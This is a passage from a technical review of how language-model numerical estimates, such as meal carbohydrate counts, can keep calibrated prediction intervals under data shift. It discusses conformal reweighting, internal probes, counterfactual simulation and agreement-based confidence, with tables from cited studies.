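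A good error predictor can reduce the loss of coverage if each meal's interval is a fixed multiple of its predicted error, rather than the same width for every meal. Suppose the predicted error averages 10 grams in English, which is correct, and 25 grams in the other languages, where the true average is 30. If errors are again exponential, 90% coverage in English requires a multiple of 2.3. Coverage in the other languages would then be about 85% instead of 54%, although a typical interval would extend 58 grams either side of the prediction. If the predicted error stayed at 10 grams in those languages, coverage would remain at 54%.

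*QuantSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of numerical forecasts, tests whether models state wider intervals when their estimates are less accurate. It notes that conformal prediction adjusts a model from outside and does not test this ability. The ability matters more after a shift, when the old adjustment may no longer fit.

### What reweighting can restore

If only the mix of inputs has changed, giving more weight to the old examples that resemble new ones can restore coverage. Each old example gets the weight:

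weight = frequency of such inputs in the new data / frequency in the old data

Suppose 100 old meals include 80 sandwiches, all with errors below 10 grams, and 20 stews, with errors spread evenly from 10 to 30 grams. The limit that covers 90% of these meals is 20 grams. In the new data, 80% of meals are stews, so the same limit covers all the sandwiches but only half of the stews, or 60% of meals in total. With reweighting, each sandwich counts 0.25 times and each stew 4 times. The limit rises to 27.5 grams, which covers 90% of the new meals. (The calculation leaves out a small correction for sample size.)

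Most of the weight now falls on 20 stews, so the limit is only about as precise as one from 31 equally weighted meals. Reweighting also depends on three assumptions:

- The errors for a given kind of input have not changed.
- The old data include every kind of input that occurs in the new data.
- The estimated weights are close to the true ones.

A relation shift breaks the first assumption. If stews now come in larger portions, their errors can grow while the weights stay the same.

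*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates the weights from embeddings, so that texts with similar meanings count as similar inputs. When the subject changed on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, this method kept coverage closer to the intended level than ordinary conformal prediction did. In his thesis, Ulmer also relaxes the exchangeability condition. He applies his method to sets of possible next tokens in generated text and reports smaller sets with better coverage. Neither test included intervals for predicted numbers.

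Reweighting could correct for a different mix of dishes, but not for lower accuracy on the same dishes in another language. If the embeddings separate English from Spanish, the old data contain nothing that resembles the new inputs. If they place translations together, the English meals get ordinary weights, and the method assumes that the model is equally accurate in both languages. But in the paired tests on meals, the smaller SFT model's error differed by 7.27 grams between the two languages.

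Another approach assumes that the new data contain the same groups as the old data in unknown proportions. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate which group each input belongs to. One version of its coverage guarantee requires the classifier to be multicalibrated. In a test on detecting false statements by language models, ordinary conformal prediction, like the new method, came close to the target coverage on average. But its coverage varied more across mixes of groups, so an average over many shifts can hide poor coverage in the one a user faces. The new method's intervals can be wider than necessary when the shift is mild.

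Ratings by language models are closer to numerical prediction from text. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared nine conformal methods for ratings of summaries and reasoning, with a target of 90% coverage. The true ratings are whole numbers, so extending an interval to the nearest possible rating improved coverage. For example, an interval of 3.2 to 3.9 contains no whole number, so it can't contain the true rating unless it is extended. This adjustment does not account for shift and would not help if annotators in a new domain used the scale differently.

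Reports on shifted data need to give both the coverage and the width of prediction intervals. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (2026), which tests formulas that a language model helped to find, measures coverage on familiar and unfamiliar inputs and compares interval widths. The same figures for meal or price predictions would show whether a model's intervals widen enough when its errors grow.

With some labelled examples from the new domain, a user can set new intervals directly instead of reweighting. A 90% interval needs at least nine examples, and with nine the limit is the largest of their errors. With 100 examples, the true coverage would usually lie between about 84% and 95%. This also works for relation shifts, as long as later inputs come from the same source as the labelled examples.

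### Signals from inside the model

Some internal features seem to remain more reliable signals of correctness than others when the data shifts. Huang and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether Llama-3-8B's answers were right, on tasks that included judging whether an item's price lies between two bounds. A common method trains a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, using examples of right and wrong answers. The probe can use any feature that correlates with mistakes in those examples, even one that doesn't affect the answer.

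Their alternative, counterfactual simulation, uses only features that do affect the answer. It has two stages:

1. The researchers find the part of the hidden state that represents a step in the solution, such as whether the price is above the lower bound. They check this by copying that part from one input to another and seeing whether the answer changes as expected.
2. For a new question, they copy the same part into several familiar questions. If the model's answers consistently follow from the copied step, they treat its original answer as more likely to be right.

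The score in the table is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each cell shows the score on familiar questions, then on altered ones:

| Task and change | Token probability | Probe at the end of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two bounds, new currency symbol | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.96, 0.63 | 0.91, 0.86 |
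| Which person a sentence refers to, names in another language | 0.94, 0.77 | 0.82, 0.61 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text added | 0.81, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.69 | 0.79, 0.81 |

The probe was the best of the three signals on familiar price questions but had almost no advantage over token probability after the currency symbol changed. The injera example describes this failure. The critic also learned from labelled errors, yet its ranking hardly got worse, so training on familiar errors doesn't always produce a fragile signal. The difference might be because the critic is a full language model and the probe is a single simple layer, but the tasks and shifts also differed.

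Not every change hurt the simpler signals. When Huang and colleagues asked for facts in another language, the score for token probability rose from 0.80 to 0.87. The losses they found under other changes might also be smaller with less damaging alterations.

All these tasks have right and wrong answers. Counterfactual simulation also requires researchers to know at least part of how the model solves the task. For the price question, the model makes two comparisons. For a carbohydrate estimate, it would have to do more, including recalling a food's composition, assuming a portion and adding up several foods. Researchers might start by testing something simpler, such as whether the estimate changes with the stated weight.

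### Calibration across languages

In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) tested a confidence signal that can be built without knowing the correct answers. They asked a model each question twice and recorded whether the two answers agreed. They then trained a small model on many such pairs to predict agreement from the hidden state at the end of a single answer, and adjusted its predictions to match the observed agreement rates. They used the adjusted prediction as an estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

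They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers. To test a change of language, they fitted the signal on mathematics problems in some of eight languages and tested it on the others. They also switched between two sets of mathematics problems and between three sets of factual questions. These are averages over up to nine open reasoning models:

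| Signal | New language | New mathematics problems | New factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.175 | 0.135 | 0.398 |
| Token probability | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probability, adjusted using agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Learned from pairs of answers | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |
| Agreement among 100 answers | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.141 |

The learned signal was better calibrated than token probability in all three cases, even though a shift removes its theoretical guarantee, as Zollo and colleagues note. Adjusting token probability was less reliable. An adjustment fitted on one collection helped in new languages but made calibration worse on new mathematics problems.

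Agreement among 100 answers to the same question was the best-calibrated confidence signal throughout. It needs no fitting to earlier data, so a shift can't make an old correction wrong, but it requires 100 answers to every question. Its calibration error was three to four times as high on factual questions as on mathematics, so the type of question mattered more than the change of language.

Carbohydrate estimates depend heavily on recalled facts, so the factual questions may be the better guide. The method would need a new definition of agreement, since two estimates of the same meal rarely match exactly. A tolerance of 7.5 grams would count estimates of 50 and 55 grams as agreeing, but it could also count answers that share a bias as agreeing.
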